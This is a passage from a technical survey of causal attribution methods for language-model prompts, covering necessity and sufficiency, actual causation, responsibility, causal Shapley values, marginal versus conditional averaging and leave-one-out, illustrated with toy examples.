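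The result also depends on how common the other word is. If it appears in 90% of prompts, the effect falls to 0.05 for $S_{\text{either}}$ and rises to 0.45 for $S_{\text{both}}$. Choosing a distribution for the other words is itself difficult. The average is therefore a reasonable way to judge whether a phrase in a prompt template usually matters, but it is less suitable for explaining one output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use it to explain single outputs by setting $\alpha$ to the feature's value in the input, but the first word then gets the same number whether or not the second word is there.

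Estimating the average directly means setting the feature to $\alpha$ in every training example, running the network on each and repeating this for every $\alpha$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid most of these runs with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the score near one point from its value, slopes and curvature there:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx S(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 S(\mu)\,\Sigma\big).$$

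Here $\mu$ lists the average of every feature, except that feature $i$ has the value $\alpha$. The matrix $\nabla^2 S$ holds the second derivatives, and $\Sigma$ holds the covariances between features, with zeros for feature $i$ because it no longer varies. The first-derivative terms drop out because deviations from an average cancel. For example, if a score is $x^2$ and $x$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average score is 2. The score at the mean is 1, and the second-derivative term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1 = 1$, for a total of 2. The researchers then fit a polynomial to the estimates for several values of $\alpha$ and use it to predict the effect of any other value without more runs.

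The shortcut assumes that changing one input feature does not change the others. This assumption fails when a network's outputs become its next inputs, as in a language model. For recurrent networks of this kind, Chattopadhyay and colleagues take each training sequence, set the feature to $\alpha$, and let the network continue from there. They then compute the averages and covariances from the results. They applied this method to a network that predicts flight data.

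In another experiment, they trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences in which only the first three inputs determined the label. The network learned to ignore the third input anyway, since replacing it with noise did not change any predictions in a million sequences. Their method gave this input a score of 0, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive score.

For text, the Taylor step looks doubtful because an average of several embeddings is unlikely to match any real word. Averaging over actual replacements would be safer.

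### Necessary words and sufficient words

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, separate two ideas that an average effect mixes together. Let $X = 1$ if a word is in the prompt and $Y = 1$ if the output occurs, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the outcomes with and without the word. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PN} &= P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1),\\
\text{PS} &= P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0),\\
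\text{PNS} &= P(Y_1 = 1,\, Y_0 = 0).
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the output would have disappeared without the word, among prompts where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the word would have produced the output, among prompts where neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, over all prompts, that the output would occur with the word and not without it.

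Necessity and sufficiency, taken separately, distinguish the two toy scores. Suppose again that each word appears in half of all prompts. In $S_{\text{either}}$, a word has a necessity of 1/2, because the other word is there to replace it half the time, and a sufficiency of 1. In $S_{\text{both}}$, its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 1/2. PNS is 1/2 for both scores. Adding a word never lowers either score, so PNS equals the average causal effect of adding the word, which is why that effect was the same for both scores.

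In medicine and law, frequencies usually give only a range for each probability, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. A language model that always picks its most probable token avoids this problem, since a researcher can run each prompt both ways.

Sampling brings the problem back. Suppose a model's next token is "barking" with probability 0.8 if the prompt says "dog" and 0.2 if it says "cat". The formulas of Tian and Pearl put the necessity of "dog" between

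$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.8} = 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\min(0.8,\; 1 - 0.2)}{0.8} = 1.$$

More runs with new noise will not narrow this range, because the exact necessity depends on how the random choices for "dog" correspond to those for "cat". It is exactly 0.75 under monotonicity, the assumption that whenever "cat" would produce "barking", "dog" would too. If "barking" and "crying" are the only possible tokens, the Gumbel-max rule guarantees monotonicity, because changing "cat" to "dog" makes "barking" more likely and "crying" less likely. The sampling rule can therefore determine how necessary a word appears to be.

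Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, apply necessity and sufficiency to individual words in text classification. Their system selects some words of a text and predicts a label from those words alone. With $Z_j$ recording whether the system selects word $j$, and $Z_{-j}$ recording its other selections, each selected word gets

$$\text{CPNS}_j = P\big(Y(Z_j = z_j, Z_{-j} = z_{-j}) = y,\;\; Y(Z_j \neq z_j, Z_{-j} = z_{-j}) \neq y \,\big|\, X = x\big).$$

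This is the chance that the selection produces label $y$ and that dropping word $j$ from it would change the label. A selection's score is the geometric mean of its words' scores, so it is 0 if any word scores 0. For $S_{\text{either}}$, selecting both words scores 0 and selecting only one scores 1. The researchers intend this because they want selections with nothing redundant, but anyone who needed to know that the date appeared twice would miss the second mention. The researchers tested the method on reviews and medical records, not on generated text.

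### Actual causes

Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency describe a population of prompts, while theories of actual causation concern what caused one particular event. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced B anyway. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but it doesn't pass the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle otherwise.

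The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. A set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. $X = x$ and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables $W$, such that the outcome does not occur when we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at its actual values.
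3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test with some surrounding facts held fixed. In the bottle example, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes Billy's throw a cause.

For $S_{\text{both}}$, each word is an actual cause, since removing either one changes the outcome. For $S_{\text{either}}$, only the two words together are an actual cause. Removing one word doesn't change the outcome while the other is present, and Halpern's definition does not allow us to suppose the other is absent when we test one word alone. Earlier versions of the definition did allow this, so they count each word as a cause.

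The answer also depends on which variables the description includes. Suppose one mention of the meeting date is in an email and the other is in a calendar entry. The model copies the date from the email and never uses the calendar. If the two mentions are the only variables, the pair is the cause. If we add variables for which mention the model used, the case is like Suzy and Billy. We can freeze the fact that the model did not use the calendar, which makes the email alone the cause. Finding out which mention the model used may require studying the reasoning it generated or its internal activations.

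### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, which makes it awkward as an attribution score. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number, using the original definition of a cause. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a variable, that variable has a degree of responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A variable that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In $S_{\text{both}}$ the output depends on each word, so $k = 0$ and each has responsibility 1. In $S_{\text{either}}$ we must first remove the other word, so $k = 1$ and each has responsibility 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the winner's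 six supporters has responsibility 1.

Responsibility scores fit human judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was for the result of a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted their answers better than a simple but-for test did. This makes the scores plausible to people, though they may not be faithful to how a language model produces its output.

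### Computing actual causes for neural networks

Finding actual causes means searching through combinations of variables to change and variables to freeze, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a search that finds every minimal cause of a small network's prediction. The inputs are yes-or-no features, and the user supplies equations for how they affect one another.

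In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. The algorithm picks a feature to change, such as high expenses. Each remaining feature can either respond to the change or stay frozen at its actual value. The algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the risk score for a whole group of these combinations at once, so it doesn't have to try each one. It discards the group if the entire range is above the threshold, and it has found a cause if the entire range is below. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats the calculation. Here, changing high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only when the applicant's unsecured exposure is frozen.

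On artificial problems, the search finished every run with up to 28 features within three minutes, but no run with 34 features. More than two-thirds of the finished runs had several minimal causes, and 18% had none. Strobel and colleagues also applied the search to a network that flags US food-assistance cases for review. When they ignored how the features affect one another, the median number of causes per case rose from 23 to 50, and about 15% of those were spurious.

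Researchers have not applied this work to text generation. With $n$ features, the number of groups to check can grow roughly as $3^n$, which is about 3.5 billion when $n$ is 20. Text would make the search larger, because a token has tens of thousands of possible replacements and a yes-or-no feature has only one. A search over text would also need a suitable causal model. Beckers offers a starting point, with variables for the prompt, each generated token and the finished output. But the generated tokens in that model are random, whereas Halpern's definition requires the background conditions to fix every variable. To apply the definition, a researcher would have to make the language model always choose its most probable token, or record the sampling noise and treat it as a background condition.

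### Shapley values over interventions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine starting with no words and setting them to their actual values one at a time. Each word gets the change in the score at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders. For $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n - |A| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big],$$

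where $N$ is the set of all words and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $A$ come before word $i$. In the version that Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose, $v$ is the average score under an intervention:

$$v(A) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid do(X_A = x_A)].$$

In the toy scores, suppose words outside $A$ take their baseline value of 0. Adding the first word to $A$ raises $S_{\text{either}}$ by 1, and adding the second doesn't change it. $S_{\text{both}}$ rises by 1 only when the second word is added. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so every Shapley value is 1/2, whether either word is enough or both are required.

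Shapley values are popular because no other rule has all four of these properties:

- The values add up to the total change in the score, which here gives completeness.
- A word that never changes the score gets 0.
- Two words that always make the same contribution get the same value.
- If a score is a weighted sum of other scores, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Responsibility lacks the first property. In the 11–0 election, if the baseline is everyone voting for the loser, each voter has a Shapley value of 1/11 but a responsibility of 1/6, so the responsibilities add up to more than 1. When the vote is 6–5, the winner's supporters have a Shapley value of 1/6 each but a responsibility of 1.

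The intervention in $v$ matters when one feature affects another, as when a prompt affects the model's written working. Suppose the working copies a fact from the prompt and the answer copies it from the working. If we treat the prompt and working as separate inputs and blank out whichever is not in $A$, the working gets all the credit and the prompt gets 0. If setting the prompt also changes the working, as Heskes and colleagues recommend, each gets 1/2. They also discuss a version that counts only orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give the prompt all the credit.

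Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that for a yes-or-no output, $v(A)$ measures sufficiency, which is the probability that the output still occurs when we keep the words in $A$ and draw the others at random. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average increase in sufficiency from adding it to a random set of words. Watson and colleagues argue that reporting which sets are sufficient would be more informative, since the average does not reveal this.

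### Choosing a definition for the task

The table lists the values for one word at input (1, 1) unless otherwise noted. The average effect and the two probabilities are based on the assumption that each word appears in half of all prompts.

| Definition | Either word suffices | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one word | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of removing both words | −1 | −1 |
| Average causal effect | 1/4 | 1/4 |
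| Probability of necessity | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 | 1/2 |
| Actual cause (Halpern's 2015 definition) | The pair | Each word |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose both mentions of the meeting date are wrong and a developer wants the model to stop repeating the error. Correcting only one mention will not help. Halpern's definition finds the set of words the developer needs, one whose removal changes the output and which contains no unnecessary words. For $S_{\text{either}}$, the set is the pair of words, while for $S_{\text{both}}$, either word alone is enough. The developer could not tell from a Shapley value of 1/2 for each word whether to make one correction or two.

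*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects actual causes with an older method for finding faults in machines. In one example, an And-gate feeds into an Or-gate whose other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. A broken Or-gate would explain the failure, but a broken And-gate alone would not, so the Or-gate has responsibility 1 and the And-gate has 0. Bertossi shows that for a common type of fault model, the actual causes are exactly the components that appear in some minimal diagnosis, a set of faults that explains the failure and contains no unnecessary ones. Responsibility also works as an attribution score for a classifier whose inner workings are unknown, although computing it exactly is intractable in general.

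Blame applies to the people who wrote the words, and it depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility the agent should have expected before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} P(s) \times (\text{responsibility in situation } s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the agent gave to situation $s$. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle has a live bullet, the person who fired it has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose someone adds the first word to a shared prompt and thinks there is an even chance that the second is already there. For $S_{\text{either}}$ the expected responsibility is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$. For $S_{\text{both}}$ it is 1/2, because nothing happens if the second word is missing. Chockler and Halpern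 also consider using what the agent should have known, as a court might for a doctor who failed to check a patient's blood pressure. Their definition ignores intentions, so it can't settle moral blame by itself.

A reader who wants a passage that supports the model's answer needs sufficiency instead. Watson and colleagues search for minimal sufficient sets, which keep the output the same with at least some chosen probability, such as 0.9, when everything else varies. $S_{\text{either}}$ has two such sets, one for each word, so either mention of the date could serve as a source. $S_{\text{both}}$ has only one, containing both words, because a single word preserves the output only half the time. The search has to consider many subsets, and Watson and colleagues describe it as feasible for a moderate number of features. For a long prompt, it would probably have to use sentences or paragraphs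 rather than single tokens.

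## What must be assumed for a word's causal effect to be well defined?

The definitions in the last section all compare the score with a word in place to the score without it. That comparison has a single answer only under certain assumptions. Feder and colleagues list three for causal studies that involve text: ignorability, consistency and positivity. Their example is an online forum where each post carries a male or a female icon, and the owners want to know whether the female icon reduces the number of likes. Let $T$ be the icon, $Y$ the number of likes and $X$ whatever affects both. The three assumptions let the owners calculate the average number of likes under icon $a$ from ordinary records:

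$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\, T = a]\,\big].$$

The inner average compares posts with the same $X$, and the outer average weights each value of $X$ by how common it is. A researcher who can rerun a language model doesn't need this formula, but each assumption has a counterpart for prompts.

### Setting a word or finding it in a log

Ignorability means that the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. It fails on the forum if only experienced users change the default male icon, because their posts would get more likes anyway. Assigning each user's icon by coin flip would restore it. For a prompt, ignorability holds when a researcher sets the word, since that choice doesn't depend on how the model would have responded.

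Estimating effects from a log of user prompts is much riskier. Suppose a company wants to know whether "please" makes its model's answers longer. Half of all requests are detailed and get 400-word answers, and the other half are brief and get 100-word answers. "Please" has no effect on length, but it appears in 80% of the detailed requests and 20% of the brief ones. Answers to requests with "please" therefore average 340 words and answers to those without it average 160, an apparent effect of 180 words. Comparing requests with and without "please" separately within the detailed group and the brief group gives the correct effect of 0.

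This correction works only if the analyst has identified every property of a request that tends to accompany "please" and also affects the answer. A model's log is in one way easier to work with than a forum's, because the model's answer depends only on its input and the sampling noise. A log that records the whole input therefore contains every confounder. But a complete comparison would need pairs of requests identical except for "please", and a log will have very few of those, so the analyst has to summarise the rest of each request.

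Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe the resulting trade-off. A crude summary can leave out confounders, but a rich one can predict the word of interest almost perfectly, so that hardly any requests with the same summary differ in that word. They tried several summaries on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the true difference. A detailed numerical summary, the MPNet sentence embedding, had much worse overlap between the two groups than any other summary. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap without much loss of accuracy. Still, every estimate's confidence interval included both the true effect and zero. A company with access to its model can avoid this problem by adding or removing "please" in logged prompts and running them again.

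### Several ways to remove a word

Consistency requires each treatment to have one definite outcome for each unit. It fails on the forum if red and blue female icons have different effects and nobody recorded the colour. Feder and colleagues point out that random assignment doesn't help here, because the treatment itself is ambiguous. "Removing a word" is ambiguous in the same way:

| Operation | Input after removing "dog" | Other changes |
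|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | "Can you stop the from" | "from" moves to an earlier position |
| Mask the token | A special token stands between "the" and "from" | The special token may have effects of its own |
| Zero the embedding | A vector of zeros stands between "the" and "from" | The vector probably matches no real token |
| Replace the token | "Can you stop the cat from" | "cat" brings its own meaning |

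Deleting a word, the most natural interpretation of "removing" it, also shifts every later token to an earlier position. Language models take position into account, so the measured effect combines the loss of the word with the shift.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the effect of removing a token can depend on what replaces it. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with a padding token, which normally fills out short inputs, lowered this to 0.890. Using "a" instead gave 0.977, and "not" gave 0.457. The effect of removing the comma was therefore a fall of 0.089, 0.002 or 0.522.

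The simplest solution is to name the replacement, as in "the effect of replacing 'dog' with 'cat'". Another is to average over many replacements with stated weights, but the weights then become part of the effect's definition.

Consistency also fails when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, as could happen if a model kept a memory of earlier prompts. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, advise researchers who generate text for experiments to avoid models with memory and not to process prompts in batches, because batching may create unknown correlations between the results.

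### Edited prompts outside the training distribution

Positivity requires every kind of unit to have some chance of receiving each treatment:

$$0 < P(T = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If every post about childbirth carried the female icon, we couldn't tell from the forum's records how such posts would have fared with the male icon. A researcher with a model can create the missing case, because the model returns a score for any sequence of tokens. So the effect exists even for a prompt that nobody would ever write. But it is hard to interpret for a prompt like "Can you stop the from", because training has much less control over a model's behaviour on text unlike the training text.

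Kim and colleagues argue that erasing a word can make it look important even when it isn't, because neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so erasing almost any word can lower the score. In film reviews, words that people had labelled as neutral had an average attribution of 0.175 when a padding token replaced them and 0.053 when plausible words did. This is suggestive, but the classifier might have used some words that people consider neutral. Large language models are also trained on text with many typing errors and fragments, so broken prompts may affect them less than they affected these small classifiers.

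### Marginal or conditional averaging?

The problem of strange inputs gets worse when a method drops many words at once, as Shapley values require. If the method keeps the words in a set $A$, something has to fill the other positions. Researchers disagree about where the filling should come from:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x_A, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x_A, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_A = x_A\big].$$

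Marginal averaging replaces the dropped words with samples from their overall distribution, regardless of the words kept, while conditional averaging uses only replacements that occur alongside the kept words.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-feature example that shows the difference. In a version for text, let $x_1$ record whether a prompt contains "Burkina" and $x_2$ whether it contains "Faso". Half of all prompts contain both words and the other half contain neither. The score depends only on the first word, so $S = x_1$. For a prompt with both words, the averages are:

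| Words kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Burkina" | 1 | 1 |
| "Faso" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when they keep "Faso" alone. Marginal averaging then includes "Burkina" half the time. Conditional averaging always includes it, because the two words always occur together. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{marginal:}\quad & \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - \tfrac12)\big] = \tfrac12, & \phi_2 &= \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0,\\
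\text{conditional:}\quad & \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac14, & \phi_2 &= \tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac14.
\end{aligned}$$

Conditional averaging gives "Faso" half of the credit although the score $S$ never depends on it. This doesn't violate the rule that a word which never changes the score gets 0, because the rule applies to $v$, and conditional averaging makes $v$ depend on "Faso".

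Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is right because attribution is a causal question about the model. They distinguish features of the real world from the model's inputs. "Burkina" and "Faso" go together in the world, but a researcher can set one in the input without changing the other. Setting a variable removes its dependence on the variables that normally accompany it, so the average score under $do(X_A = x_A)$ is the marginal average. The dropped words still depend on one another, so the method should draw them together from a single real example.

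Rozenfeld (2024) explains in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* where the unearned credit comes from. Suppose a method adds causes before their effects. If "Burkina" caused "Faso" to appear, "Burkina" would get 1/2 and "Faso" would get 0. If "Faso" caused "Burkina", the values would be reversed. The conditional values of 1/4 for each word are the average of these two cases, as if each word caused the other. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation.

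### The case for conditioning

Those who prefer conditional averaging object that the marginal method creates unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* itself describes a driving-licence holder who is too young to drive, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes a person in census data who has never married but is a husband. For a prompt, keeping "dog" and filling the other five positions from an unrelated request would usually produce nonsense. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that treating related features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even when the model is linear.

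In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each normal example had 20 numbers that were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In each outlier, the first five numbers were close to the opposite value from the other 15. A detector classified every example correctly, so an explanation of an outlier should have given those five numbers the most credit. Marginal averaging failed to do this in about a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors. Marginal averaging filled in numbers from another example, which often mixed values near 0 with values near 1 and so created new outliers.

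Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal scores can hide bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal score for sex was 0. Conditional averaging gave similar explanations for both networks. Similarly, in the toy example, a second model with $S = x_2$ would match the first on every real prompt. Conditional averaging gives both models the same values, while marginal averaging reverses the values from one model to the other.

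Whether this counts against marginal averaging depends on the question being asked. If the new network infers sex from other features, a marginal score of 0 for the sex input is correct, but it doesn't show that the network is fair. Marginal averaging is harder to defend when a model is manipulated in a different way. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that base their predictions on race alone for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones. Marginal averaging can then give race no credit, even though race determines every prediction on realistic inputs.

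Conditional averaging has practical problems too. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that changing a model's behaviour on rare inputs can also manipulate conditional scores. They also note that estimating the averages from a dataset fails when an example has unique values, because the example then matches only itself and every feature gets the same credit. This would be a serious problem for long prompts, since even a few of their words may appear together nowhere else. Sampling from a model of the data avoids this problem, but each incomplete input may then take 10 to 100 runs.

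*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right method depends on what one wants to know. Marginal averaging suits questions about what the model does with its inputs, and conditional averaging suits questions about which features carry information about the outcome. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for Shapley attribution, use marginal averaging by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). One compromise, described in *RelShap* (2026), keeps the intervention but discards unrealistic inputs, so the result depends on the classifier used to identify them.

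Input attribution is meant to identify what a particular model's output depends on, so Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about credit, which is that a word the model ignores should get 0. But this doesn't settle which replacements to use. Choosing natural replacements for a word, holding the rest of the prompt fixed and running the model is still an intervention.

With either kind of averaging, the result describes the model, not the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose, so for a given reading, diabetes is less likely if the patient ate more carbohydrates. Carbohydrates therefore get negative credit in a diabetes prediction, although one breakfast does not prevent the disease. Martin and Haufe use knowledge of the real causes to remove this credit.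 But the negative credit is correct as an explanation of the predictor, because a good predictor should take breakfast into account.

### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

A recent method for language models uses natural replacements in this way. The Probabilistic Attribution score, which Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose, compares the probability of a response $y$ given the full prompt with its probability when the value of one token is unknown:

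$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{-i})}.$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ left open. The prompt doesn't get shorter, so no other token moves. The numerator is the usual product of next-token probabilities. For the denominator, let $x^{(v)}$ be the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$. Adding up over every token in the vocabulary gives

$$P(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v} P(y \mid x^{(v)})\, B(v), \qquad B(v) = P(X_i = v \mid x_{-i}).$$

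The weight $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the words on both sides, which a left-to-right language model can't report directly. It can report the probability of $v$ after the earlier words $x_{<i}$, and the probability of the later prompt words $x_{>i}$ after that. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$B(v) = \frac{P(v \mid x_{<i})\; P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)}{\sum_u P(u \mid x_{<i})\; P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, u)}.$$

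Every term is now a product of next-token probabilities. Suppose only three words could fill the fifth position of "Can you stop the dog from", with these made-up probabilities:

| Word | Probability after "Can you stop the" | Probability of "from" next | Weight $B$ | Probability of "barking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| baby | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.06 |
| leak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/6 | about 0 |

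Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and dividing each by their total of 0.30 gives weights of $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac16$. With "dog" unknown, the probability of "barking" is $\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac13 \times 0.06 = 0.42$. The score for "dog" is therefore $\ln(0.8 / 0.42) \approx 0.64$.

Another use of Bayes' rule gives a second reading of the score:

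$$A_i = \log \frac{P(X_i = x_i \mid x_{-i}, y)}{P(X_i = x_i \mid x_{-i})}.$$

The score measures how much easier the prompt token is to guess once the response is known. In the example, "barking" raises the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.95, and the logarithm of the ratio is again 0.64. A negative score means the response makes the real token harder to guess, because other tokens would have made that response more likely.

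Kim and colleagues used the same kind of average for text classifiers in 2020. They took their weights from BERT, which is trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so they didn't need Bayes' rule. Shilpika and colleagues take the weights from the model they are explaining. They describe the score as parameter-free because the user has no settings to choose, but the score still depends heavily on the weights. If the weights came from overall word frequencies, for example 10% for "dog", 10% for "baby" and 80% for "leak", the score for "dog" would be 2.23.

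The method's weights are conditional, but it avoids the error in the "Burkina Faso" example because it drops only one token at a time. If $S = x_1$ is the probability of the response, changing "Faso" while "Burkina" stays in place has no effect, so "Faso" correctly gets 0. But "Burkina" also gets 0, because no other first word is possible given "Faso", so the sum has only one term and the probability of the response doesn't change. Marginal weights would give "Burkina" a score of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Kim and colleagues also average over two tokens together, which would give the pair the same score.

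A score near 0 can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use a token or that the rest of the prompt makes the token predictable. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts and found signs of the second case. In the newer models, tokens with scores near 0 were mostly ones the model could easily guess from the remaining words. The score is better at measuring what a token adds to the rest of the prompt than at showing whether the model relies on the token.

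One of their examples also shows that a token's effect can differ from a word's. A prompt about the Cassini space probe began with "Passage", which the model's tokenizer split into "Pass" and "age". The second token had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence", the end of "Sentence". Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" made the model's answer more coherent, but the non-word "Passentence" produced the same improvement.

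### The effect of a word and the effect of a concept

People who ask about a word's effect often want to know the effect of what it expresses. A developer who measures the effect of "please" may be interested in politeness. Deleting "please" from a request that also says "thank you" leaves it polite, so a replacement effect of 0 doesn't show that politeness has no effect. Rewriting the whole request to be rude would change its politeness, but it would probably also change its length and level of detail.

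Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects of such a concept. The natural effect compares texts that have it with texts that don't and lets everything else differ as it usually does. In the log example, the 180-word difference would be the natural effect of politeness if "please" were its only sign. The isolated effect changes the concept and keeps the same distribution of everything else. With $t = 1$ for a polite request and $u$ for its other properties, it is

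$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P^*}\big[S(1, u) - S(0, u)\big].$$

The analyst also has to choose and state the distribution $P^*$. Suppose politeness added 20 words to answers to detailed requests and none to answers to brief ones. The isolated effect would average 10 words over all requests, half of which are detailed, but 16 words over the polite requests, 80% of which are detailed.

An isolated effect makes sense only if the concept can change while everything else stays the same. Imai and Nakamura call this assumption separability. They use biographies written or reproduced by a language model to study how a military background affects voters' ratings of political candidates. Separability requires that a candidate's other features don't determine whether the biography mentions military service, and that mentioning it doesn't automatically change those features. Asking a model for a biography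 with military experience doesn't guarantee separability, since the model has learned which features tend to occur together and may change several at once. Imai and Nakamura use the model's internal representation of each biography to adjust for the other features. As a check, they use those features to estimate the probability that each biography mentions military service. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 suggest that the assumption fails.

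The outcomes in their study are survey respondents' ratings from 0 to 100, and much related research also measures human readers' responses. Reading one version of a biography affects how a respondent reads the other, so these studies need averages over many people. Rerunning a language model avoids this problem, but separability is still necessary because it concerns the text rather than the reader.

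Some concepts clearly cannot be changed on their own. Making a prompt formal, for example, requires removing its slang. Other cases depend on what the researcher means by the concept. Feder and colleagues consider changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" should certainly become "colours", but it is less clear whether "Congress" should become "Parliament". If the researcher is studying spelling, "Congress" should stay. If the researcher is studying what a British writer would have written, the subject matter might change too, and the measured effect would include that change.

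## How are causal contributions measured by changing the text?

After choosing a score and a way of removing words, a researcher must choose which edited prompts to run. Trying every combination is impossible for all but the shortest prompts, so practical methods run some of them and estimate the results for the rest. These methods differ most in how many words they change at once, which determines whether they can detect words that matter only together. The prompt that mentions a meeting's date twice is a useful test of this, because the model's answer changes only if both mentions are removed.

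### One word at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It takes a prompt and a fixed response, deletes one token, reruns the model on what remains, and repeats this for every token. Captum, a software library for attribution, scores token $i$ as

$$G_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without that token. A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs. The same runs can explain any part of the response, because each one gives a probability for every response token.

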